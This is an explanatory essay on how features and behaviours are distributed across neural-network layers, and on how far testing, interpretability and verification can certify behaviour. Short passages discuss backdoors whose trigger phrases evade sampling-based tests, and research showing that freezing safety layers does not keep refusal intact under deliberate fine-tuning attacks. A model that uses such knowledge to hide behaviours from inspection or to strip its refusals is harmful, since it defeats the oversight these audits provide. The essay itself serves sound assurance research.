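# Where neural networks store learned behaviour, layer by layer, and how far their behaviour can be certified

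## What does it mean to say that a layer holds a feature or a behaviour?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose details are learned from examples rather than specified by a programmer. It turns numbers (the pixels of an image, a coded passage of text, a robot's camera feed) into other numbers (a score for each label, a probability for each possible next word, a motor command). It does this in a series of steps called layers, which can number from two or three to more than a hundred. Much research on trained networks tries to establish which layer is responsible for what. Researchers report, for instance, that the early layers of an image classifier respond to edges, or that a language model's refusals depend on a band of layers in the middle. Such claims are ambiguous because "in layer 12" has at least three meanings, and a layer can hold a feature or behaviour in any one of these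 senses without the other two.

### Layers, weights and activations

A network with $L$ layers is a composition of functions,

$$f = f_L \circ \dots \circ f_2 \circ f_1,$$

which means that $f_1$ acts on the input, $f_2$ acts on the result, and so on up to the output. Write $h_0$ for the input and $h_\ell = f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$ for what comes out of layer $\ell$. In the plainest kind of network, the kind that Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2025), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, take as their starting point, each layer computes (up to a scaling factor)

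$$h_\ell = \sigma(W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell),$$

where $W_\ell$ is a matrix, $b_\ell$ is a vector, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately, such as $\max(0, z)$. The entries of $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are the layer's weights. Training adjusts them in many small steps that lower the network's error on the examples, and afterwards they stay fixed. The entries of $h_\ell$ are the layer's activations, and they come out differently for every input. A trained network has one set of weights and as many sets of activations as there are inputs. Layers near the input are "shallow" and layers near the output are "deep".

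Current language models are mostly transformers, and there a layer is a block with two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network (often called an MLP) then transforms the vector at each position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the computation, leaving out a rescaling step, as

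$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Each layer adds to its input rather than replacing it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that this is why researchers call the running vector the residual stream. After layer $\ell$, the stream is the original input vector plus everything that layers 1 to $\ell$ have added. Whatever layer 3 adds is therefore still there at layer 12, unless a layer in between cancels it. If someone deletes what layer 12 adds, the rest of the network still runs, whereas in a network where each layer replaced its input, the same deletion would cut the output off from the input.

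A feature is a property of the input or of the intended output that activations represent, such as that the picture shows a dog or that the sentence is in French. A behaviour is a pattern in the network's outputs over a stated set of inputs, such as refusing requests for help with a burglary. A behaviour belongs to the whole network $f$, so assigning it to a single layer $f_\ell$ requires a convention, and the conventions differ.

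### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who says that a behaviour is in layer 12 may mean that an observer could tell from that layer's activations whether the relevant feature is present. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the feature from one layer's activations. The probe does not alter the network. According to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), a linear probe measures only how well a linear rule can separate the classes at that layer.

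The speaker may instead mean that the outputs depend on layer 12, which has to be tested by intervening on the network. Ablation removes or blanks a part of the network to see how the outputs change. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another and records the change in the output. If $M$ is a score of the output, such as how strongly it favours the right answer, the effect of patching a part $S$ on input $x$ is $M(f(x))$ minus the score when the copied activations replace those of $S$.

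The claim may also be about history, meaning that training changed layer 12's weights and the behaviour appeared. This meaning comes up most with fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained network on new data. Engineers often freeze some layers during fine-tuning, which means they hold those layers' weights fixed. They may also leave the original weights unchanged and train a LoRA adapter, a small, low-rank addition to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix.

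A network small enough to check by hand can pull the three claims apart. Its input is a pair of switches, $a$ and $b$, each set to 0 or 1, and it should output 1 exactly when they differ. It has a running vector with six places, which starts as $(a, b, 0, 0, 0, 0)$, and four layers that each fill one empty place. Layer 1 copies $b$ into the third place; call the copy $p$. Layer 2 adds $a$ and $p$ and folds the sum back at 1,

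$$t = (a + p) - 2\max(0,\ a + p - 1),$$

which gives 0 for equal switches and 1 for different ones. Layer 3 writes a second copy of $t$. Layer 4 writes $w \cdot a$, where $w$ is a weight that starts at 1. The network's output is $t$, and nothing uses what layers 3 and 4 write.

Now suppose an engineer freezes layers 1 to 3 and fine-tunes layer 4 with weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks every trainable weight slightly at each step. The output doesn't depend on layer 4, so the training data have no effect on $w$, but weight decay still shrinks it from 1 to, say, 0.9.

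| Layer | What it writes | Inputs (of 4) on which the best probe can tell whether the switches differ | Correct outputs (of 4) after ablation | Did fine-tuning change its weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a copy of $b$ | 2 | 2 | no |
| 2 | 1 if the switches differ, otherwise 0 | 4 | 2 | no |
| 3 | a copy of layer 2's number | 4 | 4 | no |
| 4 | $w \cdot a$ | 2 | 4 | yes |

Two out of four is no better than guessing. The output depends on layer 1, yet no probe, however complex, could find the answer in what layer 1 writes, because $b$ alone carries no information about whether the switches differ. Patching confirms the dependence, since copying $p$ from the run on $(0,0)$ into the run on $(0,1)$ changes the output from 1 to 0. Layer 3 holds the answer in readable form but does not affect the output. Fine-tuning altered only layer 4, which neither holds the answer in readable form nor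 affects the output. Three researchers could therefore all measure correctly and still give different answers: layer 4 from comparing weights before and after fine-tuning, layers 2 and 3 from probing, and layers 1 and 2 from ablation.

The table assumes that the probe gets only what each layer writes as input. In transformers, researchers commonly probe the whole residual stream after a given layer. Here, a probe of the whole stream after layer 4 would get all four inputs right, because $t$ is still in the vector. "Readable at layer 4" would then be true, but we would learn nothing from it about what layer 4 itself computes.

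Networks that nobody built to make a point show similar separations. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both readable-but-unused and used-but-barely-readable activations in an image model that counts objects. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, found that the layers whose attention patterns and representations fine-tuning changed most were often not the ones that mattered most for performance. (They measured change in the models' internal activity and not in the weights themselves, so this is a near relative of the weight-change claim.)

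Researchers use "feature" in different senses, so the word alone doesn't show which one a writer means. Barez and colleagues count something in a network's activations as a feature only if it both predicts a concept and influences the output. A looser usage, common in work with probes, requires only that it predict the concept. Layer 3 of the switch network holds a perfect feature in this looser sense but none under Barez and colleagues' definition.

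### Testing, explaining and certifying

Where a behaviour sits is a separate matter from how anyone can be sure that the network has it, or lacks it. Testing runs the network on a finite sample of inputs and looks at the outputs. Explaining gives an account of which parts compute what. Certifying establishes that the behaviour meets a specification on every input in a stated set. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, write the typical specification as

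$$x \in D_{\text{in}} \implies f(x) \in D_{\text{out}},$$

so that whenever the input lies in one set, the output must lie in another. Training gives no such guarantee, however accurate the network that comes out of it.

The switch network shows how much the three can differ. Suppose each switch can take any value between 0 and 1, and the specification requires the output to stay below 0.5 whenever the switches are equal. Tests on $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ both pass, but at $(0.5, 0.5)$ the sum is 1 and so is the output. This single counterexample refutes the specification. Half of all equal settings fail, so a few more samples would have exposed the problem. Sampling helps much less against a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, if the trigger is a phrase that no tester would think to type.

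The network does satisfy a different specification, which is that the output never exceeds 1 when $a$ and $b$ are both between 0 and 1. If $a + b$ is at most 1, the output equals $a + b$. If $a + b$ is more than 1, the output equals $2 - (a + b)$, which is less than 1. This proof covers infinitely many inputs and does not depend on knowing which layer does what.

An explanation can turn into a certificate if it is exact and leaves nothing out. The explanation "Layer 1 fetches $b$, and layer 2 checks whether the switches differ" fits all four original inputs and agrees with the ablations, but it is wrong about $(0.5, 0.5)$. The more exact explanation, that layer 2 folds the sum at 1, gets that case right, and the proof above is little more than this explanation written out. For large networks, explanations are rarely close to exact or complete. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit, meaning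 a subset of a network's parts said to carry out a particular computation, typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is supposed to explain. They still see this kind of work as necessary for showing that a network lacks some capability, because in their view behavioural tests can only confirm that one is present.

A verifier is a program that looks for proofs. A sound verifier never certifies a network that breaks the specification, but its result may be inconclusive. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) distinguishes incomplete verifiers, which may return "unknown", from complete ones. Complete verifiers keep splitting the problem until they find a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time. In the worst case, the computation they need grows exponentially with the size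 of the problem.

A certificate covers only the property and the network it is stated for. The most studied property, local robustness, requires a classifier to give the same label to every input within a small distance of one particular example, but places no requirement on other inputs. Manino and colleagues point out that a proof about an idealised network can fail to hold for the code that actually runs, because computer arithmetic rounds numbers.

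A weaker kind of certificate is also possible, based on statistics. If 3,000 inputs drawn independently from a stated distribution produce no failures, the failure rate under that distribution is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, because a network with a higher rate would pass all 3,000 trials less than 5% of the time. This certificate doesn't rule out rare failures, and it no longer applies if the inputs come from a different distribution or if someone searches for inputs that cause failures.

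### Why the location would matter

Tests leave gaps and proofs take a lot of computation, so it would help to know which layers can hold a behaviour. If a dangerous behaviour could only be stored in layers 10 to 14 of a language model, an inspector could examine those five layers and ignore the rest, and a clean result would be evidence that the model lacks the behaviour. If a safe behaviour could only be stored there, a company that lets customers fine-tune its model could freeze those layers and promise that the behaviour would survive any customer's data.

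*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* identifies a small run of adjacent middle layers as crucial for telling malicious queries from normal ones, so those layers are an obvious thing to protect. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found that freezing layers chosen in this general way helped when a few harmful examples got into the training data by accident, but did not preserve refusal against a deliberate attack.

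Both forms of assurance require that the behaviour had to be in a particular layer, but a measurement that finds it in layer 12 describes only one network after one training run. The inspector needs to know that no training process could have put the behaviour elsewhere, and that the inspection would detect it if it were in that layer. The company needs to know that the behaviour cannot change while the layer's weights stay the same, which neither a probe nor an ablation establishes. A frozen layer still computes the same function, but earlier layers can change its input and later layers can override its result. In the switch network, the comparison did not have to be in layer 2. Layer 3 also receives $a$ and $p$, so if someone froze layer 2 in a state where it wrote nothing, training could still give layer 3 the weights to compute $t$ and write it into the output's place.

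## When every layer is trained, where do learned features end up?

In the usual picture, a trained network's features go from simple to abstract with depth. The shallow layers of an image classifier respond to edges and patches of colour, and the deep layers to parts of objects and then whole objects. Language models show a similar progression. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) report that syntactic features give way to semantic ones through the early and middle layers.

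This picture describes the kind of feature each layer tends to represent, but not how much of a task each layer learns. Nobody sets that in advance in ordinary training. The training algorithm adjusts every layer at once, and the best adjustment for one layer depends on what the others currently do. To find out how much each layer learns, researchers have deleted layers, reset them, tracked how well each one separates the classes, and trained some layers on different data from the rest. The results vary a good deal with the architecture, the data and the training settings.

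### Four stages in language models

Lad and colleagues either deleted a single layer or swapped two neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, which have between 12 and 48 layers. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and models with more layers lost less accuracy. Swapping did less harm than deleting, which suggests that some neighbouring layers can do their work in either order.

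The first layer was the clear exception. Removing or moving it made the models spread their predictions over a great many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in the Pythia models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions after that swap.

To explain this pattern, Lad and colleagues proposed that language models work in four stages. They call the first detokenization. Models receive text in tokens, which often split a word or a name into pieces, and the early layers rejoin the pieces. Attention in these layers goes disproportionately to the five preceding tokens. In one Pythia model, a component of layer 2 moves information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece.

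In the next stage, feature engineering, the model builds features it could use for later predictions. For example, probes for places and dates improve sharply in this region. But the model makes little progress on the prediction itself. Lad and colleagues checked this with the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the residual stream after an intermediate layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there.

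Prediction ensembling begins around the midpoint of the network. Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become common, peaking about 85% of the way through, and the logit-lens prediction starts to approach the final one. The name reflects the idea that many neurons contribute to each prediction. When Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the next token would be "ing", probes on groups of these neurons did better than probes on any single one. In the last few layers, neurons that lower probabilities outnumber neurons that raise them. Lad and colleagues call this stage residual sharpening and suggest that it removes features the model no longer needs and adjusts the model's confidence.

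*Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) also uses the logit lens and reports a compatible pattern. The correct next token tends to appear around the middle layers, though sometimes in an early one, and later layers mostly raise its probability.

The four stages are a hypothesis about where each kind of work usually happens. Lad and colleagues stress that the boundaries are fuzzy, that several stages can run at once, and that particular kinds of token probably follow their own routes. Their largest model has 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the stages may not hold for larger ones. Even if they do, someone looking for one particular behaviour, such as a refusal or a response to a trigger phrase, could use them to decide roughly where to start but not to rule out any layer.

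### What the second half of a language model does

A model that keeps most of its accuracy after losing a layer might not be using its depth for much. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, asked whether deep models use their extra layers to build new results on earlier ones or merely to spread the same computation over more steps. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B and school mathematics problems. Mathematics should need intermediate results more than most tasks do, and previous studies had found it unusually sensitive to missing layers.

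In their central experiment, they record what every layer adds to the residual stream, then run the model again with one layer skipped and record everything again. If skipping layer 20 changes what layer 50 adds, then layer 50 was using layer 20's result, directly or through the layers between them. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model substantially changed what later layers added. The effect was much smaller for layers in the second half, even though they mattered about as much as the others for the token the model was currently predicting.

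Csordás and colleagues then skipped layers only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect only at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect there, except for a few layers at the very top. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction through many largely independent adjustments, and does not compute partial answers for later use.

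Harder problems did not change this. The researchers calculated an average depth for each problem, weighting each layer by its influence on later computation. This average did not rise with the difficulty of a mathematics problem, or with the number of facts the model had to chain together to answer a question. The researchers also trained linear maps from each layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to each layer of a 14-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model looked like a stretched-out version of the smaller one. A feature found at layer 14 of a 28-layer model is therefore more likely to appear near layer 24 of a 48-layer model than at layer 14.

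Most of these measurements come from only ten problems, and the comparison of difficulties uses only twenty per level. In the same study, Csordás and colleagues also trained much smaller networks from scratch on mathematics alone, and these networks, unlike Llama, did use more layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in a design that reuses the same weights at different depths, and stronger again when the network didn't also have to learn to predict the wording of the questions. So Llama's shallow use of depth seems to depend at least partly on what developers train such models to do, and other training might distribute the same task differently across layers.

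### Resetting layers in image classifiers

Research on image classifiers had found large differences between layers some years before. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) saved a copy of each network's random starting weights, trained the network, and then reset one layer at a time. They either returned the layer to its exact starting weights (re-initialisation) or gave it new random weights from the same distribution (re-randomisation). They called a layer critical if the reset destroyed the network's accuracy and ambient if it made hardly any difference.

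One of their networks, with three layers of 256 units and a final output layer, learned to recognise handwritten digits. Re-initialising the first layer, which means returning it to its starting weights, ruined the network's accuracy, but re-initialising any other layer barely reduced it. Re-randomising any layer, which means giving it new random weights, cut accuracy to the level of guessing, even for the "ambient" layers that had tolerated re-initialisation.

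The network could do without what training had changed in an upper layer. Its output still depended on that layer, because the rest of the network had adapted to the particular random weights the layer started with. The distance between a layer's starting and final weights had no obvious relation to how well the network performed after that layer was reset, so the amount of change did not identify the critical layers.

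The pattern depended on the architecture and the task. In VGG networks, a plain convolutional design, more layers were critical, but they still clustered near the input. In ResNets, whose blocks add to a running total much as transformer layers do, the critical layers were scattered through the network. Each stage of a ResNet behaved somewhat like a small network, with the sensitive part near its start. Wider networks had more robust upper layers, and networks trained on harder tasks had fewer layers that could be reset without much harm. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, resetting one block of a 152-layer ResNet raised the average error only from 8.54% to 8.74%, excluding the first block of each stage. Although resetting any one ambient layer did little harm, performance was poor when Zhang and colleagues reset all of them together. Resetting a different selection, covering about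 half the layers, gave much better results.

### Equal steps through the layers

Resetting sorts layers into those a network can spare and those it can't, which is coarse. A finer method follows the training examples through a classifier and asks how well each layer groups them by class. Shi and colleagues define the data separation at layer $\ell$ as

$$D_\ell = \log\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{w}_\ell)}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{b}_\ell)}.$$

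Here $\Sigma^{w}_\ell$ describes how much the activations vary within each class, $\Sigma^{b}_\ell$ describes how much the class averages differ, and the trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the variances. A lower $D_\ell$ means tighter and better separated classes. The contribution of layer $\ell$ is the drop it produces, $d_\ell = D_{\ell-1} - D_\ell$.

Suppose a layer represents each picture by a single number, with two cats at 1 and 3 and two dogs at 7 and 9. The variance within each class is 1, and the variance of the class averages, 2 and 8, is 9, so $D$ is $\log(1/9)$, or about −2.2. If the next layer moves the cats to 1.5 and 2.5 and the dogs to 7.5 and 8.5, the variance within each class falls to 0.25 and $D$ falls to $\log(1/36)$, or about −3.6. That layer has contributed a reduction in $D$ of about 1.4.

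He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, used a closely related ratio, without the logarithm. They found that in many well-trained image classifiers, every layer multiplies the ratio by roughly the same factor $\rho$, so its logarithm falls in a straight line from input to output. In one 20-layer network, $\rho$ was 0.818, so the ratio halved about every three and a half layers. The straight line is absent at the start of training, when the ratio may even rise from layer to layer. Shallow layers improve faster at first, and deep layers catch up later. In the 20-layer network, the line appeared after about 100 of the 600 passes through the training data.

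He and Su conclude that if every layer makes an equal and fairly small contribution, a few neurons in a single layer are unlikely to explain a prediction, so researchers should interpret the layers together. This goes too far as an argument against all layer-by-layer interpretation, because $D_\ell$ measures only how readable the class labels are, not how much the output depends on each layer.

The law is also less general than its name suggests. For their main experiments, He and Su tried five or seven learning rates and kept the network that followed the law best. The law disappeared without batch normalisation, a step that rescales the activations within each layer. It was less clear in an 18-layer ResNet, and it failed for BERT, an early transformer language model. Networks can also reach about the same training loss and accuracy while dividing the work differently among their layers.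 He and Su showed this with two networks, one of which did not follow the law because they froze part of it during training. The other followed the law and did better on new data, with 23.85% accuracy against 19.67%.

*A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (He, 2024) reports a similar law for newer language models, using a different measure. Each layer improves the prediction of the next token by about the same factor, in transformers and in two other architectures. This need not contradict Csordás and colleagues, since a layer can improve the current prediction without any later layer building on its result. It fits less easily with the finding that the logit lens shows little progress in the first half of a model. The discrepancy may arise because the logit lens misses information that is present but not yet in a form the final output step can read.

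Theorists have proved versions of the law for linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear function $\sigma$. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) contains a proof that separation improves by at least a constant factor per layer. Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, derive a factor that is exactly the same at every layer. In a network with $L$ layers of width $N$, the whole stack multiplies the ratio by approximately

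$$e^{-rL/N},$$

where $r$ depends on the data and the architecture. When the layers are wide, depth and width matter only through $L/N$, so a network twice as deep and twice as wide would achieve the same total separation in steps half the size. The derivation assumes very symmetrical data, in which all classes are interchangeable and so are all examples within a class. When Gawade and colleagues trained networks on randomly sampled data, the first layers made slower progress than the theory predicts, and the later ones then followed the predicted factor.

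For linear networks, the result also depends on the choice of measure. He and Su note that a linear transformation leaves their version of the ratio roughly unchanged, so it can't measure progress through a linear network. Shi and colleagues compared that version with their own, defined above, on the same trained networks. The two gave similar curves for nonlinear networks, but only Shi and colleagues' version showed differences between the layers of linear ones.

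### Springs, friction and noise

Shi and colleagues, writing in *Physical Review Letters*, use a mechanical analogy to explain why just as many networks break the law as follow it. In the analogy, springs join a row of blocks on a table. The left end of the chain is fixed to a wall, and the right end is pulled out to a distance $y$. Each spring stands for a layer, and its stretch stands for $d_\ell$, the separation that the layer contributes. The pull stands for the training error, which the network can reduce only by separating the data. Friction under the blocks stands for nonlinearity, and random shaking stands for noise in training.

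Each block has a spring on either side. If the springs have stiffness $k$, the net pull on block $\ell$ is $k(d_{\ell+1} - d_\ell)$. On a frictionless table, the blocks settle only when every net pull is zero, so all the springs stretch equally, as in He and Su's law. With friction $\mu$, a block stops as soon as the net pull has dropped to $\mu$, and each spring ends up longer than the one to its left by $\mu/k$. For $L$ blocks, provided the initial pull is strong enough to move them all, block $\ell$ comes to rest at

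$$x_\ell = \frac{y\,\ell}{L+1} - \frac{\mu}{k}\left(\frac{L\ell}{2} - \frac{\ell(\ell-1)}{2}\right).$$

For example, suppose three blocks are joined by four springs, with $y = 4$, $k = 1$ and $\mu = 0.2$. The first term alone would put the blocks at 1, 2 and 3. The second term shifts them back by $0.2 \times 1.5 = 0.3$, $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$ and $0.2 \times 1.5 = 0.3$, to 0.7, 1.6 and 2.7. The springs then have lengths 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, which add up to 4, but the spring nearest the pull has stretched almost twice as far as the one at the wall.

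In a network, the gradient is the counterpart of the pull, and it determines how training changes each weight. The training algorithm computes the gradient at the output and passes it back towards the input through each layer's nonlinear function. A function such as $\max(0, z)$ blocks the gradient wherever its output is zero. Shallow layers therefore receive a more degraded gradient than deep ones, and the deep layers do more of the separation.

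Shaking the chain loosens it. In the model, friction can differ between rightward movement, $\mu_{\rightarrow}$, and leftward movement, $\mu_{\leftarrow}$. Without noise the blocks only ever move right, so leftward friction plays no part. Under strong noise they jitter both ways, and the effective friction becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_{\rightarrow} - \mu_{\leftarrow}).$$

If friction is 0.2 in both directions, it cancels and the four springs have equal lengths. If leftward friction is 0.6, the effective friction is −0.2, and the lengths reverse to 1.3, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7, which means the shallow layers do most of the feature learning. Shi and colleagues argue that real networks resemble this second case because noise accumulates as activations pass from layer to layer, so the deepest layers have the noisiest gradients.

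They tested the analogy on networks with seven hidden layers that classify handwritten digits. They varied the nonlinearity through the shape of $\sigma$, from fully linear to $\max(0, z)$. They varied the noise in four ways: by corrupting the data, by raising the learning rate (the size of each training step), by using smaller batches of examples per step, and by dropout, which blanks random activations during training. All four had the same effect. More nonlinearity shifted the separation towards deep layers, and more noise shifted it towards shallow ones. Three runs of a single architecture on a single task show how large the shift can be:

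| Learning rate | Batch size | Dropout | Layers that contribute most to separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 200 | none | deep |
| 0.001 | 100 | 10% | all about equally |
| 0.003 | 50 | 20% | shallow |

The task and the network design are the same in every row. Someone who inspected only the first network would have good evidence that this architecture learns digits mainly in its deep layers, but that conclusion would be wrong for the third network. The division between layers can also change within one network during training. Shi and colleagues trained a convolutional network until its deep layers were doing most of the separation, then switched on 5% dropout and kept training. The layers' contributions evened out and accuracy on new images improved. When they later raised dropout to 30%, the shallow layers did most of the separation and accuracy fell.

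Accuracy was usually highest when the layers contributed equally. A network trained at three learning rates scored 91.93%, 92.52% and 89.99% on new digits, and its layers contributed most equally in the 92.52% run. This gives developers some reason to prefer equal contributions, but there are exceptions. When Shi and colleagues varied the learning rate on CIFAR-10, the deep layers contributed slightly more in the best networks.

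The theory covers networks whose inner layers are alike. Most of the experiments use fully connected networks with layers of equal width, and the researchers resized the activations in their main convolutional experiments so that every layer had the same shape. They found similar curves for networks that predict numbers instead of classes, using prediction error in place of $D_\ell$. They did not test transformers, and they say that networks with dissimilar layers will need new definitions and new mechanical models. They chose friction and noise values that made the springs resemble the networks, rather than deriving them from the equations of training. The theory can therefore predict which way a change in settings should move the separation, but not how much layer 5 will contribute in a new network.

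Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, raise a different limitation. The theory covers only how well a linear rule could predict the target from each layer, not why the activations of deep layers often shrink to very few dimensions. They observed this shrinkage in several kinds of network, including small ones that learned to control simulated robots by imitation. A robot's action in these tasks consists of two or three numbers. In the layers nearest the output, the activations varied in only about that many dimensions, and a linear rule could already predict the action about as well as the whole network could. Here too the effect depended on a training setting, as it did not appear without weight decay.

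### Which layers learn a shortcut?

Data separation describes a whole task, whereas safety questions tend to concern one unwanted behaviour. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) studied one such behaviour, the use of shortcuts. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but fails elsewhere, such as recognising a water bird by the water behind it. They built shortcuts into three image datasets. In CIFAR-10, they blended a small handwritten digit that usually matched the photograph's class into the corner of each photograph. In Waterbirds, they paired birds with particular backgrounds, and in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, they made hair colour correlate with gender. They also made a clean version of each dataset, in which the extra cue predicted nothing.

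They used four architectures: VGG-11, ResNet-18, DeiT-Ti (a small transformer for images) and ConvNeXt-T (a modernised convolutional network). They divided each into six blocks, numbered 0 to 5, with the final linear classifier as block 5. To measure a block's role, they trained two copies of a network side by side from the same starting weights. One copy saw only clean images. The other copied the chosen block from the clean network after every training step and trained its remaining blocks on skewed versions of the same images. They also ran the reverse, copying the block from a network trained on skewed images into one whose other blocks trained on clean images. All the blocks could therefore adapt to one another throughout training, and only the data differed.

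Tsoy and Konstantinov measure damage by the error on clean test images. For a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the error was 4.3% after clean training and 25.3% after skewed training, so the shortcut added 21 percentage points. They calculate two shares of this damage for each block. Encoding is the share that disappears when only that block gets clean training, and forgetting is the share that appears when only that block gets skewed training. For block 4, encoding was 66%, so clean training of this block alone prevented about 14 of the 21 points. Forgetting was 5%, so skewed training of this block alone added about one point.

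These are the results for all four architectures on the same dataset, with the sums taken over all six blocks:

| Architecture | Encoding, largest block | Encoding, sum | Forgetting, largest block | Forgetting, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 49% | 151% | 1% | 3% |
| ResNet-18 | 66% | 144% | 5% | 11% |
| VGG-11 | 53% | 108% | 10% | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 76% | 136% | 2% | 3% |

No block accounts for the whole shortcut on either measure. Because the blocks interact, their shares do not sum to anything close to 100%, except for encoding in VGG-11. Block 4's share is 66%, but the other five blocks' shares add up to another 78%, so the 66% does not mean that two-thirds of the shortcut sits in block 4.

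To allow for the interactions, Tsoy and Konstantinov also measured groups of blocks, starting with block 0 and adding one block at a time towards the output, so the increases add up to 100% by construction. Encoding rose mostly before the final classifier, but which blocks contributed most depended on the shortcut. The transformer encoded the digit in the corner mainly in blocks 1 and 2, while the convolutional networks encoded it mostly around block 3. On CelebA, where the cue is more abstract, block 4 contributed most in every architecture. The final classifier accounted for 67% to 88% of forgetting in every case.

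In DeiT-Ti on CIFAR-10, skewed training of the final classifier causes no forgetting when the earlier blocks have had normal training. When the earlier blocks have had skewed training too, a normally trained classifier avoids 81% of the forgetting. The earlier blocks must therefore have kept most of the information needed to recognise the objects. "Forgetting" is a slightly misleading word for what the final classifier does, because it stops using information that the network still holds.

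The dataset explained 46% of the variation in the location of encoding, and the architecture explained 26%. The optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) explained 34% of the variation in forgetting, and how consistently the cue matched the class explained 21%. The optimiser's influence is consistent with Shi and colleagues' finding that training settings can move learning between layers, although the two studies measure different things.

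Tsoy and Konstantinov tried to weaken the shortcuts by changing the learning rate or weight decay of particular blocks, and by freezing all but one block. A statistical model based mainly on the encoding and forgetting shares explained 32% to 54% of the variation in how well the learning-rate changes and the freezing worked, but no more than 7% for weight decay. Because the shares differ so much from case to case, Tsoy and Konstantinov advise choosing, for each dataset and architecture, which layers to freeze or train more slowly.

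## In principle, can any layer be made to produce any behaviour?

Whether training could have put a behaviour in a different layer depends on which functions a network can compute when only some of its weights can change. For linear networks, we can work this out in a few lines of algebra. For realistic networks, there are only partial results, though some are surprisingly strong.

### Editing one layer of a linear network

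Take a network in which every layer does nothing except multiply by a square matrix. The whole network then multiplies its input by a single matrix, $M = W_L \cdots W_2 W_1$. Suppose we want it to compute another matrix $T$ instead, so that the required change is $E = T - M$, and we may edit only layer $\ell$. Write $A$ for the product of the layers above it, nearer the output, and $B$ for the product of the layers below it, nearer the input. Then $M = A W_\ell B$, and adding $\Delta W_\ell$ to the layer gives

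$$A(W_\ell + \Delta W_\ell)B = M + A\,\Delta W_\ell\,B.$$

The edit works if $A\,\Delta W_\ell\,B = E$. If every frozen layer is invertible, which means that it never sends two different inputs to the same output, then $A$ and $B$ have inverses and

$$\Delta W_\ell = A^{-1} E B^{-1}.$$

The factors $A^{-1}$ and $B^{-1}$ cancel the effects of the later and earlier layers, respectively. The formula holds for every $\ell$ and every $T$, so any layer in such a network can produce any linear behaviour.

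For example, write $\mathrm{diag}(p, q)$ for the matrix that multiplies the first of two numbers by $p$ and the second by $q$. Let $W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ and $W_2 = \mathrm{diag}(1, 3)$, so the network computes $\mathrm{diag}(2, 3)$. The target is $\mathrm{diag}(2, -3)$, which flips the sign of the second output, and so $E = \mathrm{diag}(0, -6)$. Editing layer 1 alone requires

$$\Delta W_1 = W_2^{-1}E = \mathrm{diag}(0, -2), \quad \text{so } W_1 \text{ becomes } \mathrm{diag}(2, -1).$$

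Editing layer 2 alone requires

$$\Delta W_2 = E\,W_1^{-1} = \mathrm{diag}(0, -6), \quad \text{so } W_2 \text{ becomes } \mathrm{diag}(1, -3).$$

The two edited networks give the same output on every input, so nobody could tell from the outputs which layer the engineer had changed. They differ only in their internal values. For example, on the input $(1, 1)$, layer 1 produces $(2, -1)$ in the first network and $(2, 1)$ in the second.

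The edit to layer 1 is smaller because layer 2 triples the second number. If layer 2 multiplied that number by 0.003 instead, the second entry of $W_1$ would have to go from 1 to −1,000 to reach the same target. Invertibility guarantees that an edit exists, but the edit may be very large.

### Spreading the edit over several layers

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. Multiplying by an invertible matrix leaves the rank unchanged, so a single-layer edit always has the same rank as $E$. In a network 4,096 units wide, that rank can be as high as 4,096, far higher than that of a rank-16 LoRA adapter.

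Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, worked out how much rank each layer needs if all of them may change. With two layers, the change in the whole map is

$$(W_2 + \Delta W_2)(W_1 + \Delta W_1) - W_2 W_1 = W_2\,\Delta W_1 + \Delta W_2\,(W_1 + \Delta W_1).$$

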